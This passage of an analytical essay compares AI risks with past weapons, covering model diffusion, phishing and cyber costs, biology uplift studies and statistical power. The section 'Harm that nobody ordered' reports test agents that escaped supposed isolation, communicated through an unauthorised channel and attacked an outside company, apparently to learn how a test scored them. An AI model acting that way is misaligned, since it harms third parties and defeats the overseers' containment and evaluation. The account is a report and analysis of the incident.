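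Copying weakens the link between the number of weapons and the capacity to manufacture them, but does not remove it, because a model needs computer chips to run. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States and China have more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power. A copied model is also not a weapon in the sense that a bomb is. Someone with a copy of a model that can give advice about viruses still needs a laboratory to use that advice.

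Access to AI is also wider than access to nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments only two, whereas governments built every nuclear weapon. Openness can help computer security. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders more than attackers, because flaws are hard to hide anyway and many programmers can help correct them. An army, by contrast, gains nothing by publishing the location of its minefields. Public knowledge about software therefore differs from both nuclear secrets and knowledge about pathogens, since a programmer can send a repair to millions of machines in a day and nobody can repair human immune systems that way.

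Evidence that access raises harm is clearest for cheap, frequent crimes. Grey and Segerie cite a comparison in which 65 per cent of AI-written phishing emails succeeded, against 60 per cent of those people wrote, and took 40 per cent less time to write. The quality hardly changed, but the number of successes per hour of writing rose by about 80 per cent:

(65 / 60) / 0.6 ≈ 1.8

They also cite research in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, broke into some test websites for about $10 an attempt, an eighth of the cost of a human expert. Falling costs mainly increase the number of attacks, and are weak evidence about whether the worst attack has become more harmful.

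For rare, very large attacks, the barriers are harder to measure. In the Munk Debate, according to Video Highlight, Mitchell replied that terrorists could already find information about weapons online, and that the complexity of society protected it from such plots. In late 2024, a review by a US national commission similarly found no meaningful increase in the risk of biological weapons from AI over existing sources of information. Yet experts have been slow to see how quickly that evidence becomes outdated. Grey and Segerie report that 46 specialists expected AI to match leading virology teams at solving laboratory problems only after 2030, but tests soon showed that it already had.

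### Harm that nobody ordered

The reasons governments did not use gas and nuclear weapons more widely all influenced people who could choose whether to use them, but an AI agent could do damage that no person chose.

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, were taking a test of hacking ability when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source a week later. METR (August 2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them, not to steal its answers.

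Earlier weapons also caused unintended harm. Anthrax escaped from the Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk, and fallout from the Castle Bravo test reached inhabited islands. In both accidents, wind carried the material away. The AI agents, however, found a way out and attacked a particular outside target, which is closer to what a hostile government does than to a leak.

People still made the decisions that led to the attack. They trained the agents, asked them to hack, ran many at once and trusted the barriers around them. Stricter isolation or closer monitoring might have prevented it, so the incident does not show that such systems are uncontrollable. The harm was to a company's computers, and one case is not enough to estimate a rate. But the incident does show that these systems can attack without anyone choosing to, so the eighty-one years in which leaders chose not to launch nuclear weapons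 offer little reassurance about them.

### Faster capabilities, uncertain harm

Tests can show that AI is getting better at a dangerous task long before anyone knows whether more people will be harmed. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that new models had exceeded the earlier trend in cyber ability. Extending that trend would therefore have underestimated their capability.

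The corresponding forecast of harm is much less certain, because attackers were not using their full capacity even before these models existed. Grey and Segerie describe a "cyberattack overhang", in which states could already devastate one another's infrastructure but refrain from doing so. They cite American claims that Chinese state hackers have infiltrated US infrastructure systems. Some of the largest losses have involved no attacker. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights, interrupted hospitals and banks, and cost more than $5 billion. Losses that depend on restraint, accidents, or how many organisations rely on the same supplier would not double if attackers became twice as skilled.

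In biology and chemistry, more steps separate a computer's answer from a casualty. According to Grey and Segerie, researchers once reversed the aim of an AI model for drug discovery, and within six hours it had proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules. That number is as theoretical as the old estimates of how many people a ton of mustard gas could kill. Somebody would still have to make a substance, keep it stable and spread it. By one expert estimate, about 30,000 people worldwide could follow even basic instructions for assembling a virus in 2022.

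Hong and colleagues (February 2026) gave 153 novices laboratory tasks and compared those who had help from AI models with those who did not. AI produced no statistically significant gain on the main measure. Tests comparing models with virologists had suggested that the models could give useful advice, but access to a model did not reliably turn novices into capable laboratory workers.

A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. If 10 per cent of novices succeeded without AI and 20 per cent succeeded with it, a trial with 76 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about 40 per cent of the time. The result is therefore better evidence against a very large benefit than against a moderate one, which could matter if many people tried.

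The participants were also beginners, and a trained biologist who is stuck on one step may gain more from good advice. The trial used models from mid-2025. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early October 2026, so this one remains the best direct measurement of how much AI helps novices in the laboratory.
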